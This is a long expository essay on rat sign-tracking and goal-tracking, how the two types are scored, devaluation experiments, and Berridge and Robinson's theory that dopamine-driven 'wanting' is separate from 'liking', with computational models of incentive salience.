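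Sign-trackers do take longer to give up than goal-trackers. Townsend and Smith cite experiments in which rats that went to the lever persisted after the food had stopped, while rats that went to the cup gave up sooner. Researchers often treat this as a sign that the cue has acquired value of its own. It is compatible with that, but it doesn't require it. Under the learning rule for stored values, each unrewarded cue removes a fixed share, α, of whatever value is left:

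V ← (1 − α)V

With a learning rate (α) of 0.1, the cue's value falls to about a tenth of its starting level after 22 unrewarded presentations. With an α of 0.02, this takes about 114. An animal that corrects a stored value bit by bit will therefore keep going to the cue for some time after one that infers the food has ended would stop. Slow extinction may be better evidence of how the animal updates the cue's value than of what it wants.

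### When the food loses its worth

Extinction gives the animal new experience of the cue, whereas devaluation does not. Morrison, Bamkole and Nicola (2015), in *Sign Tracking, but Not Goal Tracking, is Resistant to Outcome Devaluation*, trained 48 rats with a lever that came out for eight seconds before a drop of sugar solution. Half the rats later drank the solution in their home cages and immediately received an injection of lithium chloride, which made them ill. The other half received the drink and the injection on different days, so they had no reason to connect the two. The next day, all the rats saw the lever again, without sugar.

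The rats that had been ill after drinking kept pressing the lever, on average more than before, while their visits to the sugar cup tended to decline. They had acquired an aversion, because many of them refused the solution entirely when it was offered a few hours later. Morrison and colleagues concluded that attraction to the lever does not depend on any representation of the sugar. They acknowledge that the rats may have pressed more simply because they spent less time at the cup and so had more time for the lever.

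Their result is better evidence about sign-tracking as a behaviour than about sign-trackers as a type of rat. They scored each rat from −1, for one that only visits the cup, to +1, for one that only touches the lever, and called the upper half sign-trackers. But the cutoff was −0.466, so this half included rats that mostly went to the cup and that other laboratories would have called goal-trackers. No rat went exclusively or almost exclusively to the lever. The rise in lever pressing came mainly from the lower half, and the upper half showed no reliable change in lever pressing or cup visits.

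Derman and colleagues (2018) reached the opposite conclusion. Sign-tracking declined after they devalued the food, and they called it an expectancy-mediated behaviour, meaning that the lever makes the rat expect a particular food and the rat's approach depends on that expectation. *Impacts of inter-trial interval duration on a computational model of sign-tracking* (2019) objects that Derman and colleagues had no goal-trackers for comparison, so their data cannot show which response is more sensitive to devaluation. That objection is fair, but their result still conflicts with Morrison's, because sign-tracking should not have declined at all if it never depended on the food's current worth.

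One difference between the experiments is that Morrison's rats fell ill in their home cages, while Derman's fell ill where they had been trained. *Excitatory and Inhibitory Signaling in the Nucleus Accumbens Encode Different Aspects* describes work in which this difference alone determined the result, with illness reducing sign-tracking only when it occurred in the test chamber. The same paper reports a new experiment in which rats went to both the lever and the cup much less after four or five pairings of food and illness in the test chamber. Townsend and Smith judge from the work they review that a change in the chamber's value, such as the rats coming to dislike it, cannot explain the results.

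Experimenters can also devalue a food by letting the animal eat its fill, which is milder than making it ill. Keefer, Bacharach and colleagues (2020), in *Effects of Limited and Extended Pavlovian Training on Devaluation Sensitivity*, fed rats either the training pellets or their ordinary chow before a short test without food. After limited training, goal-trackers responded less if they had filled up on the pellets, but sign-trackers did not. After extended training, the sign-trackers responded less too. Adams found the reverse with lever pressing, where more training made rats *less* sensitive to the food's loss of value. If sign-tracking were an ordinary habit, extended training should have had the same effect on it.

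| Experiment | How the food lost its worth | What happened to sign-tracking |
|---|---|---|
| Morrison and colleagues | One bout of illness in the home cage | No decline |
| Keefer and colleagues, limited training | Eating to fullness | No decline in sign-trackers |
| Keefer and colleagues, extended training | Eating to fullness | Declined |
| Derman and colleagues | Illness in the test chamber | Declined |
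| *Excitatory and Inhibitory Signaling in the Nucleus Accumbens Encode Different Aspects* | Four or five bouts of illness in the test chamber | Declined sharply |

The results are consistent if sign-tracking is less sensitive to devaluation than goal-tracking, but not insensitive to it. *Excitatory and Inhibitory Signaling* takes this view, noting that even weak forms of devaluation reduce visits to the cup. The home-cage result looks solid, as *Increased Goal Tracking in Adolescent Rats Is Goal-Directed and Not Habit-Like* (2020) reports a similar shift towards the lever in young rats that had become ill from sugar pellets outside the task. It is still unclear why the place of the illness should matter so much for the lever when an aversion learned in the home cage was enough to reduce visits to the cup.

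Sign-trackers' rigidity may partly reflect a general inflexibility rather than something specific to their response to the lever. In *Individual variability in behavioral flexibility predicts sign-tracking tendency* (2015), rats learned that a light preceded food, and the experimenters then paired the food with illness. Later lever training showed which rats were sign-trackers. Those rats had kept visiting the food cup when the light came on, even though they had learned the aversion as well as the others. They had therefore failed to adjust a response directed at the food's location, before any training with the lever.

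### In what sense the cue is wanted

The lever is wanted in itself only in a limited sense, because its appeal still depends on the reward and on the animal's need for it. Rats abandon the lever when the pellets stop, and they go to it much less after the food has been thoroughly devalued. A new need can also make a lever attractive. Rats that become short of salt are at once drawn to a lever that had previously signaled only unpleasantly salty water.

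Animals also do not go to the cue merely as a means of getting food. Nine of Williams and Williams's ten pigeons kept pecking at the cue, although pecking had never brought them grain and regularly lost them some. Sanabria's results show that this loss can have a large effect on pecking, but not that the birds had ever pecked in order to get food.

The remaining possibility is that a cue becomes attractive because food follows it, and stays attractive only while food still follows it at least some of the time, even if the animal gains nothing by approaching it. The attraction can also outlast the animal's taste for the food. Morrison and colleagues found that rats pressed for a sugar solution they would soon refuse to drink, though this finding is based on the first ten trials of a single test. It is hard to establish how long the attraction can persist in this way, because every test without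 food also begins to extinguish it.

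## How sign-trackers and goal-trackers differ

In the 1930s Karl Zener rang a bell before feeding dogs that were free to move. Some dogs moved slightly towards the bell, then backed up to where they would eat. Others glanced at the bell and then stared at the food pan, and a few kept looking from one to the other. Meyer and colleagues, who recount the experiment, found much the same mix of behavior in their rats.

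If two animals know equally well that a cue means food, but only one is drawn to the cue, prediction alone can't explain the attraction. To make that argument, researchers need a reliable way to sort animals into sign-trackers and goal-trackers, and some evidence that both groups know the same thing.

### Scoring a rat

In the standard procedure, each rat first gets about 25 banana pellets a day in its home cage for two days, to make the food familiar. It then has one or two sessions in the test chamber with the lever retracted, while pellets drop into the cup at irregular times. This teaches the rat where food arrives.

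The rats then train for five days, with 25 of the eight-second lever presentations described earlier each day. The wait between presentations varies from 30 to 150 seconds, so a session lasts a little under 40 minutes. A switch records each time the rat moves the lever, and a light beam across the mouth of the cup records each time it puts its head in.

Researchers at first ranked the rats in each experiment by lever contacts and divided them into thirds. This method ignored visits to the food cup, so a rat that touched the lever 15 times and visited the cup 100 times ranked the same as one that touched the lever 15 times and never visited the cup. It would also have classed a third of the rats as goal-trackers even if all of them had gnawed the lever often. Meyer and colleagues replaced the ranking with the Pavlovian conditioned approach index, which is the mean of three scores based only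 on what the rat does while the lever is out.

| Score | Calculation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Response bias | (presses − cup entries) / (presses + cup entries) | (40 − 10) / (40 + 10) = 0.60 |
| Probability difference | share of trials with a press − share with a cup entry | 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.50 |
| Latency score | (average delay before entering the cup − average delay before pressing) / 8 seconds | (6.0 − 1.6) / 8 = 0.55 |

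The rat in the example scores 0.55 for the day. The scale runs from −1, for a rat that only visits the cup, to +1, for one that only presses the lever. The final index is the average of the scores from the fourth and fifth days. Rats at 0.5 or above count as sign-trackers, rats at −0.5 or below as goal-trackers, and the rest as intermediates. If the example rat behaved the same way on both days, it would narrowly qualify as a sign-tracker.

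Meyer and colleagues chose cut-offs of 0.5 and −0.5 after examining 370 of their rats trial by trial. Rats scoring above 0.5 or below −0.5 made only one of the two responses on more than half of the trials. Rats scoring between the cut-offs made both responses on most trials. Of the full sample of 1,878 rats, all male, 35 per cent were sign-trackers, 35 per cent were intermediates and 30 per cent were goal-trackers.

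They also called the cut-off "somewhat arbitrary". Godin and Huppé-Gourgues (2025), in *Behavior classification*, found values of 0.3, 0.33, 0.4 and 0.5 in common use. Some laboratories average scores from the last two days, while others use only the last day. A rat that scores 0.35 can therefore be a sign-tracker in one paper and an intermediate in another, so it is risky to compare the proportions that different studies report.

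### Working to see the lever

In *Dissociating the Predictive and Incentive Motivational Properties of Reward-Related Cues* (2009), Terry Robinson and Shelly Flagel used the difference between sign-trackers and goal-trackers to separate a cue's ability to predict reward from its ability to attract. Both kinds of rat learned to respond when the lever appeared. But in the nose-poke test, where a poke brings out the lever but no food, the lever was a much more effective reward for the sign-trackers.

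Flagel, Clark and colleagues (2011), in *A selective role for dopamine in stimulus–reward learning*, repeated the test with selectively bred rats. For 20 generations, breeders had selected one line for high activity in an unfamiliar place and another for low activity. The active line consistently produces sign-trackers and the inactive line goal-trackers, so the experimenters knew which type each rat would be before they showed it a lever.

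Trained rats from both lines poked the working hole more than the idle one, and more than control rats of their own line did, for which lever and food had been unrelated. The difference between trained rats and controls was larger in the active line (P = 0.04, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference this large about four times in 100). The comparison with controls was needed because the active rats poke more in general. Robinson and Flagel had already found the same pattern in ordinary rats, which have no such difference in baseline poking.

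Goal-trackers also worked to see the lever, but less than sign-trackers did. The two types therefore differ in how much they want the cue, although they are usually described as if only sign-trackers want it and goal-trackers treat it merely as a signal.

The nose-poke test may even make the difference look smaller than it is. *Incentive salience attribution, "sensation-seeking" and "novelty-seeking" are independent traits* (2019), a study of 1,598 rats, points out that poke counts understate the lever's value to sign-trackers, because these rats stop poking to gnaw the lever when it appears.

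In work that Meyer and colleagues review, rats learned an action that produced food and stopped performing it when the food stopped. The lever, a cue for food, then brought the action back more strongly in sign-trackers than in goal-trackers.

### Do both kinds of rat know the same thing?

Flagel and colleagues argued that their two lines learned at the same rate, because prediction could otherwise explain all of these results. If sign-trackers learned the relation between lever and pellet better, the lever would be a stronger signal for them and would attract them more for that reason.

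The growth in lever contacts over sessions in the active line did not differ reliably from the growth in cup entries in the inactive line, either in the number of responses (P = 0.08) or in how quickly the rats made them (P = 0.34). Smaller groups of five rats from each line also sped up at similar rates while the experimenters recorded dopamine in their brains.

This evidence is weaker than it sounds. A test that fails to find a difference between two groups of ten rats doesn't show that they are the same, and a P value of 0.08 is close to the usual threshold for declaring a difference. The two curves also measure different behaviours, contacts with a lever that was new to the rat and visits to a cup where it had already eaten. In Meyer and colleagues' data the rats leaned towards the cup on the first day, probably because they had eaten there before. Comparing how fast the curves rise therefore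 doesn't show whether both kinds of rat learned the same amount about the lever.

Matching learning curves also reveal little about what each rat has learned. One rat might have learned that the lever predicts a pellet in the cup, and the other only that the lever is good. They could learn these things at the same speed, but only the first rat would know where to wait.

A fairer comparison would have both kinds of rat make the same response. Ahrens, Ferguson and colleagues (2018), in *Dynamic Encoding of Incentive Salience in the Ventral Pallidum*, came close by mixing 20 lever trials and 20 tone trials in each session, with the same pellet after both. The 12 sign-trackers went to the lever on lever trials and to the cup on tone trials. In the sessions with brain recordings, the share of tone trials on which they went to the cup was at first slightly lower than the share of lever trials on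 which they went to the lever, but it rose to match. Sign-trackers can therefore learn where the food arrives and act on it, but the tone trials don't show how well they understand the lever.

Townsend and Smith cite work that found sign-tracking can resist blocking, meaning that rats go to a cue even when an earlier cue already signaled food. If attraction depended only on prediction, the redundant cue should have attracted them only weakly.

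Poor learning is unlikely to explain why goal-trackers ignore the lever. Goal-trackers in the large sample made only their usual response on more than 80 per cent of trials, and the timing of their visits to the cup, described earlier, shows that they know what the lever signals. Sign-trackers may still expect the food a little more or less strongly than goal-trackers do, but the argument does not require the two groups to have learned equally well.

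### What moves a rat along the scale

The form of the cue can matter more than the type of rat. In a study by Meyer, Cogan and Robinson, all the rats went to the cup when they heard a tone. The researchers also presented the lever and the tone together to another 47 rats. When these rats later poked for each cue, the tone was equally rewarding to both types, while the lever was far more rewarding to sign-trackers. The researchers had expected the lever to draw more of the sign-trackers' interest and leave less for the tone. Goal-trackers can evidently find a cue rewarding, but they differ from sign-trackers in how they respond to levers and other cues with a definite location.

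Amphetamine made rats work harder for both kinds of cue, and to the same extent in sign-trackers and goal-trackers. The drug thus increased the lever's value equally in both types, although its initial value differed between them.

The bred lines show that rats partly inherit their position on the scale. Breeders selected for activity in new places, not for sign-tracking, but sign-tracking increased along with activity. In ordinary rats the two traits are unrelated, so Meyer and colleagues infer that the traits share at most some of their genes. Fitzpatrick, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues (2013), in *Variation in the Form of Pavlovian Conditioned Approach Behavior*, found that the mix of types among rats of one stock also varied with the supplier and the colony. Some of this variation may come from how suppliers wean, handle and transport the rats, since early experience also has an effect.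 Hardship before weaning and isolation after it both make sign-tracking more common, while a cage full of things to explore makes goal-tracking more common.

*Increased Goal Tracking in Adolescent Rats Is Goal-Directed and Not Habit-Like* compared 32 adolescent rats with 39 adults after seven days of training. The adults clearly preferred the lever. The adolescents pressed the lever less and visited the cup more than the adults did, so they had no reliable preference for either.

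Herring, Hafenbreidel and colleagues (2026), in *A Distinct Adolescent Profile for Activity and Dopamine Release in the Nucleus Accumbens*, followed the same rats as they grew up. Most of the adolescents were goal-trackers or intermediates, and some of the goal-trackers had become sign-trackers when the experimenters retrained them at 13 to 14 weeks of age. The rise in the index fell just short of significance (P = 0.06), but the drop in cup visits was reliable. Both results come from only seven rats, the goal-trackers and intermediates among the ten in this comparison. These rats also had more training by the second test, which can move a rat towards the lever at any age, so the comparison between separate groups of adolescents and adults is better evidence.

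Females tend to score higher than males on sign-tracking. In a study of alcohol drinking, *Sex-associated differences in incentive salience and drinking behaviour*, Hakus, Foo and colleagues (2025) tested adult rats in repeated blocks over about a year. None of the females counted as a goal-tracker in any block. The rats that had no alcohol showed a similar sex difference, so drinking doesn't explain it.

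That striking result came from a small sample, with 13 females in the alcohol group and eight among the controls. In *Sensitivity to food and cocaine cues are independent traits* (2021), a far larger study, females again scored higher on average, but many animals of both sexes were goal-trackers. In *Altered Cortico-Subcortical Network After Adolescent Alcohol Exposure* (2021), females pressed the lever more often, sooner and on more trials than males, but the sexes did not differ reliably in their visits to the cup. The gap may also be temporary. In *Dorsomedial Striatum (DMS) CB1R Signaling Promotes Pavlovian Devaluation Sensitivity* (2025), females scored higher on days 8 and 9 of training, but males had caught up by day 12, the last day.

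### Impulsiveness, attention and a taste for novelty

Meyer and colleagues report that sign-trackers tend to act impulsively, responding in tests when they should hold back, but are not more impulsive in choices between a small reward now and a larger one later. The link with impulsive action is modest. It accounts for about 15 per cent of the variation in attraction to the cue, so many sign-trackers are not especially impulsive.

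Sign-trackers also seem to be worse at paying attention for long periods. Kucinski, Avila and Sarter (2022), in *Basal Forebrain Chemogenetic Inhibition Converts the Attentional Control Mode*, trained rats to report whether a light had flashed, in 40-minute sessions. Goal-trackers detected more of the flashes, and across all the rats the detection rate varied with the index. The sign-trackers fell behind particularly in the last 15 minutes. Heck and colleagues review further evidence of weaker attention in sign-trackers, along with conflicting findings.

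Serrano-Barroso, Vargas and colleagues (2019) found, in *Sign and goal tracker rats process differently the incentive salience*, that damage to the middle part of the prefrontal cortex made goal-tracking more common. A popular explanation for the differences between sign-trackers and goal-trackers predicts the opposite. It holds that the prefrontal cortex, which helps to restrain impulses and direct attention, has less control over behaviour in sign-trackers, so damaging it should produce more of them. The parts of the prefrontal cortex have different functions, so a narrower version of the explanation could still be right, but a general weakness in prefrontal control can't explain the differences.

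The evidence on novelty-seeking also conflicts. Meyer and colleagues cite a study in which sign-trackers were more eager to seek out new things. The study of 1,598 rats found no meaningful link between sign-tracking and either novelty-seeking or sensation-seeking. It deserves more weight than the earlier study because it was larger and used genetically varied rats, bred from a mix of many strains.

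Other work has linked sign-tracking to risk-taking in adults, but adolescents don't fit that pattern. *Propensity for risky choices despite lower cue reactivity in adolescent rats* (2023) gave 64 adolescent males the lever test and then a gambling task in which wins came with lights and sounds. As the title indicates, they were prone to risky choices even though reward cues had less effect on them.

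Meyer and colleagues regard the index as one sign of a broad trait, a propensity to attribute incentive salience to reward cues. They cite the nose-poke results and signs that sign-trackers also respond differently to cues for cocaine and for fear. But all rats treat a tone alike, and in the large study named above, sensitivity to a food cue and sensitivity to a cocaine cue were independent. There is good evidence that a rat's score predicts how much it will value that lever in another test, but weaker evidence that the score predicts how the rat will treat reward cues in general.

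### Why many sniffing rats score as intermediate

The index also depends on a switch that some forms of contact don't close. Townsend and Smith filmed rats under omission and saw sniffing and light touches that the switch had missed. They also filmed the same rats at the end of ordinary training, when many had intermediate scores. Most of these intermediate rats spent their time on the lever and paid little attention to the cup, and some bit and grabbed the lever as vigorously as any rat classified as a sign-tracker.

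On film, one animal turned to the lever, sniffed it and touched it lightly. But it hardly ever moved the lever and never entered the cup while the lever was out, so from the counts alone it appeared to have learned nothing.

A made-up case shows how such rats end up in the middle of the scale. Suppose a rat sniffs the lever on every trial but presses it on only two of 25 trials, once each time and after two seconds, and never visits the cup. Its response bias is 1, since all its recorded responses were presses, but its probability difference is 2/25, or 0.08. If a trial without a response is counted as an eight-second delay, as is usual, its latency score is 0.06. Although the rat attended only to the lever, its index is 0.38, well short of the cut-off.

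Across all the rats, the share of behaviour aimed at the lever correlated at only 0.40 with the rate of pressing. Rats that grabbed the lever more also pressed it more, but those that bit it more did not reliably press it more. Townsend and Smith propose using film instead of lever presses and calling a rat a sign-tracker if it directs at least 75 per cent of its behaviour at the cue.

Their remedy counts turning towards the lever as sign-tracking, but goal-trackers look at the lever too. A rat that sat still and watched the lever for most of the eight seconds would pass the 75 per cent test, although it might be using the lever only as a signal. Even so, judging by the films, many of the rats classed as intermediates almost certainly belong with the sign-trackers. This misclassification does limited harm to experiments that compare only the extremes, but more to estimates of how common each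 type is. It may also have led researchers to underestimate how closely attraction to the lever goes with working for it, since errors in a measure usually weaken its correlations.

### Two types or one scale

Meyer and colleagues plotted the scores of all 1,878 rats. On the first day, the scores formed a single lopsided peak, but by the fourth and fifth days they formed two, one near each end of the scale. This is the main evidence that sign-trackers and goal-trackers are separate types.

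Part of the pattern comes from how the scores are calculated. Any rat that makes only one of the two responses gets a response bias of exactly +1 or −1, whether it responds twice or 200 times. Near the ends of the scale, large differences in behavior produce small differences in score. Nine presses for every cup visit give a bias of 0.8, and 99 give 0.98. A smooth range of preferences would therefore pile up at both ends. The latency score doesn't push rats to the ends this way, but it closely follows the other two scores, so it adds little independent information.

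A rat can't be at the lever and the cup at once, so a slight early preference for either may grow as the rat repeats it. Godin and Huppé-Gourgues suggest that repetitive training exaggerates extreme scores in this way and may split what began as a bell-shaped distribution into two groups. They offer two methods for finding cut-offs from the data, one of which sorts the scores into clusters. But the user must tell the clustering program how many groups to find, and if told to find three, it will return three whether or not they exist.

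Some rats keep their type through long training while others change, which suggests that the types are not fixed. Meyer and colleagues cite work in which rats kept their type for up to 22 days of training. Hakus and colleagues' rats kept theirs from one block to the next for about a year, except for one male that changed from intermediate to sign-tracker. But in the 12-day experiment in which the males caught up with the females, rats that began as goal-trackers or intermediates shifted towards the lever during training. In *The attribution of incentive salience to Pavlovian alcohol cues*, Srey, Maddux and Chaudhri (2015) also saw rats change from visiting the cup to approaching the lever over 27 sessions in which the lever preceded a drink of alcohol.

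The rats whose behavior changed were Long-Evans, whereas the most stable groups were Sprague-Dawley or Wistar, so strain may explain some of the disagreement. Stable behavior is also ambiguous evidence for a trait. Hakus and colleagues retrained their rats with the same kind of lever each time, so a rat that behaved as it had before may have been remembering its earlier training.

The evidence fits a continuum better than two distinct types of rat. Sign-tracking varies with genes, upbringing, age, sex and amount of training, and traits with that many influences usually vary by degrees, as height does. The case for separating attraction from prediction can hold on a continuum too, because it requires only that rats differ more in how strongly the lever attracts them than in what they know about it. Experimenters can still test this by discarding the intermediates and comparing the two extremes,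 but the gap between those groups isn't evidence for types, because discarding the intermediates created it.

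## Wanting and liking as separate processes

Two rats can both expect a pellet and still differ in how strongly the lever attracts them. A theory by the psychologists Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson explains this difference. In *What is the role of dopamine in reward* (1998), they argue that reward is several processes that normally occur together. In *Dissecting components of reward* (2009), Berridge, Robinson and Aldridge identify three: an animal learns what predicts a reward, "wants" the reward and its cues, and "likes" the reward when it gets it.

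A hungry rat with a familiar food does all three, so an observer has no reason to separate them. But if different brain systems produce them, a drug, an injury or a change in the body could alter one without affecting the others. "Wanting" is Berridge and Robinson's everyday word for incentive salience, which they propose is produced by dopamine systems.

In the 1990s, the main rival to the view that wanting and liking are separate processes was the idea that dopamine produces pleasure. Roy Wise had proposed that dopamine-blocking drugs take the enjoyment out of food and everything associated with it. He later withdrew the claim, but many neuroscientists still believed it and most newspapers kept repeating it.

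The theory also has older roots. According to *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, Dalbir Bindra suggested in the 1970s that a cue takes on some of the motivational features of its reward. Frederick Toates added in the 1980s that a cue's pull depends on the state of the body, just as food tastes better to a hungry person.

Berridge and Robinson put "liking" and "wanting" in quotation marks to distinguish them from the conscious feelings those words ordinarily describe. The quoted terms refer to the underlying processes that usually produce those feelings but can steer behaviour without them. The theory therefore doesn't require a rat to feel a craving for the lever.

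"Wanting" also differs from a considered desire, such as the desire to see a dentist. Someone with a considered desire has an idea of what they will get and what they must do to get it. "Wanting" doesn't require this understanding of one's own actions, and it can conflict with judgment. In *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*, Zhang, Berridge and colleagues (2009) point out that an individual may be strongly drawn to something without expecting to enjoy it much, and they understand some addictions this way.

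### Reading "liking" from a rat's face

Most measures of reward do not separate wanting from liking. If a rat eats more of a food, works harder for it or chooses it over another, it evidently wants the food, but researchers can only infer that it likes it. Berridge and Robinson therefore measure liking by how a rat reacts once a taste is in its mouth.

To measure liking, researchers fit a rat with a thin tube that opens inside its cheek and pump in one millilitre of solution over a minute. A video camera records the rat's face in a mirror under the transparent floor, and a scorer watches the video in slow motion. Sugar makes a rat stick out its tongue rhythmically or to the side and lick its paws. Bitter quinine makes it gape, rub its chin and flail its forelimbs. The scorer counts a run of rhythmic tongue movements once every two seconds and a run of paw-licking once every five, so that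 the most repetitive movements don't dominate the total. The rat never has to seek the solution, so the score should not depend on how much the rat wants it.

Facial reactions to a taste seem to reflect how good the taste is to the animal, rather than what it tastes of. Human babies make distinct faces to sweet and bitter tastes on the day they are born, and apes and monkeys make similar ones. Better evidence than this resemblance comes from cases where the taste stays the same but its value changes. Rats that have been ill after a sweet drink start to gape at it, and people who acquire such an aversion report that the food tastes as sweet as before but is now unpleasant. Hunger increases rats' positive reactions, and it makes sweet things more pleasant to people without making them taste sweeter.

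### Pleasure without pursuit, and pursuit without pleasure

Rats that lose nearly all their dopamine will starve even with food in front of them, though they can still walk, chew and swallow. If dopamine produced pleasure, these rats should not enjoy sugar.

Berridge and Robinson injected 28 rats with a poison that destroys dopamine neurons, fed them through a stomach tube, and analysed the 12 that ate nothing voluntarily throughout the first series of taste tests. Eight of the 12 had lost over 98 per cent of the dopamine in the neostriatum, a large structure deep in the brain. Three of these eight had also lost over 99 per cent in the nucleus accumbens, the smaller region below it that features in most accounts of incentive salience. The 12 rats reacted to sugar as positively as undamaged rats did, and more positively to a strong solution than to a weak one. They showed the usual disgust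 at quinine.

The brainstem can produce these facial reactions without the rest of the brain, so Berridge and Robinson tested whether the damaged forebrain still influenced them. They gave eight of the damaged rats a new sweet drink three times, each time followed by an injection that made them ill. The rats' reactions changed from pleasure to disgust, as did those of undamaged rats. This change does not occur in rats whose forebrain has been disconnected from the brainstem, so the forebrain must still have influenced the reactions. In a third experiment, the sedative diazepam increased positive reactions to sugar in rats with and without dopamine.

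Berridge and Robinson's evidence on pleasure is good, although the most complete dopamine losses occurred in only three rats. Their evidence on learning is weaker. They conclude that dopamine isn't needed to learn a reward's value, but their rats learned only to dislike a taste. They acknowledge that nobody had shown whether such rats could learn to like a taste through pairing, and the experiment included no cue such as a lever or a light.

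Mice engineered to make no dopamine also stop feeding unless treated, yet they still prefer sugar water to plain water. This preference is weaker evidence than the filmed reactions, because an animal's choice may reflect either wanting or liking.

Conversely, raising dopamine should increase pursuit without increasing pleasure. *Hyperdopaminergic mutant mice have higher "wanting" but not "liking" for sweet rewards* (2003) describes mice with a tenth of the usual amount of the protein that clears released dopamine, which left them with 70 per cent more dopamine in the gaps between neurons. When the experimenters tested the mice in a runway with a sweet reward and separately scored their reactions to sugar, they found more "wanting" but no more "liking".

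Mild electrical stimulation of the lateral hypothalamus, which acts partly through dopamine, makes rats eat avidly. In an earlier experiment, Berridge and Elliot Valenstein found that this stimulation did not make the rats' facial reactions to tastes any more positive. If anything, the rats showed more disgust, suggesting that they ate more even though the food tasted slightly worse to them.

In *Intra-Accumbens Amphetamine Increases the Conditioned Incentive Salience of Sucrose Reward*, Wyvell and Berridge (2000) used the transfer procedure described earlier to test how dopamine affects the power of a cue. Rats learned to press one of two levers for sugar pellets. In separate sessions, a light came on for 30 seconds and free pellets followed. Before the test, the experimenters injected the outer part of the accumbens with either an inactive liquid or one of three doses of amphetamine, which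 raises dopamine. They then recorded how much the rats pressed the levers when no pellets were available.

Amphetamine increased the light's ability to trigger pressing, but it did not increase "liking" for sugar. No pellets were available during the test, so the increase in pressing could not have come from sugar tasting better or from new rewards for pressing.

Other chemicals do increase pleasure. Berridge and colleagues describe a spot of about a cubic millimetre in the accumbens where anandamide, a cannabis-like substance made by the brain, more than doubles both eating and positive reactions to sugar. Morphine-like drugs have a similar effect in an overlapping spot. In *Liking, Wanting, and the Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction*, Berridge and Robinson contrast the large, robust systems behind "wanting" with the smaller, more fragile ones behind "liking". If they are right,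 pursuit should be easier to intensify than pleasure.

### A disgusting cue that becomes attractive

The evidence so far separates "wanting" from "liking", and an experiment with salt also separates "wanting" from past learning. In *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, Mike Robinson (not Terry) and Berridge (2013) used a salt shortage, which is an entirely new state for laboratory rats because their ordinary diet contains plenty of salt.

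Researchers fitted twelve rats with tubes that delivered liquid into their mouths and trained them in a chamber with three levers. One lever slid out, along with a sound, before a squirt of salt solution three times as concentrated as seawater. Another, on the opposite wall and with a different sound, slid out before a squirt of sugar solution. Nothing followed the third lever. After at least 50 pairings, the rats approached and nibbled the sugar lever but turned away when the salt lever appeared, and some pressed themselves against the far wall.

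The rats then received two drugs overnight that imitate the body's signals of salt deficiency. The next day, the levers came out again without any squirts, so the rats had only ever tasted strong salt as disgusting. The first time the salt lever appeared, they went to it at once and sniffed, grasped and nibbled it. They pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day, even though it wasn't salty and pressing it had never produced salt. Their behaviour towards the sugar lever hardly changed, and they went on ignoring the third lever, so the drugs had not simply made the rats more active or more interested in levers.

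Later that day, the experimenters gave the rats the salt solution again. The rats now showed pleasure at the taste about 40 times as often as before. They then had five days to recover, with salt freely available. When the experimenters brought back the lever, it attracted the rats much less, even though they had liked the strong salt the last time they tasted it. The lever's attraction evidently depended on the rats' need for salt rather than their latest memory of it.

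In other rats, Robinson and Berridge measured Fos, a protein that accumulates in recently active neurons. Fos increased most, in the accumbens and several connected regions, when salt-deficient rats encountered the lever. Salt deficiency alone had a smaller effect. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* reports a related change in dopamine neurons, whose activity fell below its usual level when normal rats tasted salt but peaked when salt-deficient rats did.

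Most of the rats had earlier taken a standard lever test, and the salt lever attracted sign-trackers and goal-trackers equally. This does not show that goal-trackers are just as prone to "want" a cue, because the solution went straight into the mouth and there was no cup for them to visit instead. "Liking" also changed along with "wanting". Over 80 per cent of the rats made some pleasure reactions to the lever itself before they had tasted any salt. The experiment is therefore poor evidence that wanting and liking are separate, and its importance lies in what it shows about learning.

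### Why a stored value stays negative

A model-free learner has only a value for the salt lever, learned from the disgusting squirts of salt. Suppose that value is −1. The learning rule changes it only when something happens after the lever appears, and that did not happen between the last day of training and the first test. The value is therefore still −1 when the lever slides out, and the rat should back away.

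Further presentations of the lever without salt should at best have made the rats indifferent to it, because extinction only shrinks a stored value towards zero.

Stored values would not explain the rats' behavior even if "lever while short of salt" counted as a new situation with a value of its own. A new situation starts with either no value or one borrowed from the most similar old situation, so the rats would have ignored the lever or avoided it, and they did neither.

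### Adding the body's needs to the equation

Zhang and colleagues proposed a formula in which the current state of the body adjusts learned value at the moment when the animal meets the cue. In the notation used earlier, its simplest version is

Ṽ(s) = κr + γV(s′)

Ṽ(s) is the incentive salience of the cue, r is the learned value of the reward that immediately follows it, and γV(s′) is the discounted value of whatever comes later. The new term, κ (kappa), is a positive number that represents the body's present state. When that state is the same as in training, κ is 1 and the formula gives the ordinary stored value. κ is above 1 when the animal's need for the reward has grown and below 1 when the need has shrunk. Each appetite has its own κ, so a shortage of salt affects cues for salt but not cues for sugar.

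For example, a rat might hear two sounds in a row before getting sugar, where the sugar is worth 1 and γ is 0.9. The sugar comes directly after the second sound, so that sound's value is 1. No sugar comes directly after the first sound, so r is 0 there and the sound's value is 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. If amphetamine raises κ to 3, the second sound's value rises to 3 × 1 = 3, but the first sound's value stays at 0 + 0.9 = 0.9, because κ multiplies only the immediate reward.

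This prediction is useful because the first sound gives the most information about the sugar, while the sugar gives the most pleasure. Zhang and colleagues recorded neurons in the ventral pallidum, a region that receives much of the accumbens's output. Amphetamine mainly strengthened the neurons' response to the second sound, as did an earlier course of large doses. The rats also poked their noses into the sugar dish much more during the second sound than during the first.

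Multiplication fails for the salt lever, however. If the salt is worth −1.3, a κ of 5 makes it −6.5, so the deprived rat should be even more repelled. A negative κ would make the value positive but would also reverse the order of preference. Zhang and colleagues therefore add the logarithm of κ to r when a value has to cross zero. The table compares the options for a mild and a very strong salt solution.

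| Rule | Mild salt | Very strong salt |
|---|---|---|
| Learned value | −0.3 | −1.3 |
| Multiply by 5 | −1.5 | −6.5 |
| Multiply by −1 | 0.3 | 1.3 |
| Add log 5 (about 1.6) | 1.3 | 0.3 |

In the third row, the solution that was most disgusting becomes the best. In the last row, both solutions become attractive but the mild one remains better, which is closer to how preferences usually shift.

It is awkward to have two formulas and choose between them by whether the sign will change. In *A multiple attribute model resolves a conflict between additive and multiplicative models*, Smith and Read (2018) show that multiplication is enough if a reward has more than one relevant feature. In their model, a strong salt solution is good for a body that lacks salt but carries a danger of too much. They score the benefit as 0.5 for a moderate solution and 1 for a strong one, and the danger as 0 for the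 moderate solution and −1 for the strong one. The need to avoid the danger has a fixed weight of 2. The formula multiplies each feature by its own need and adds the results.

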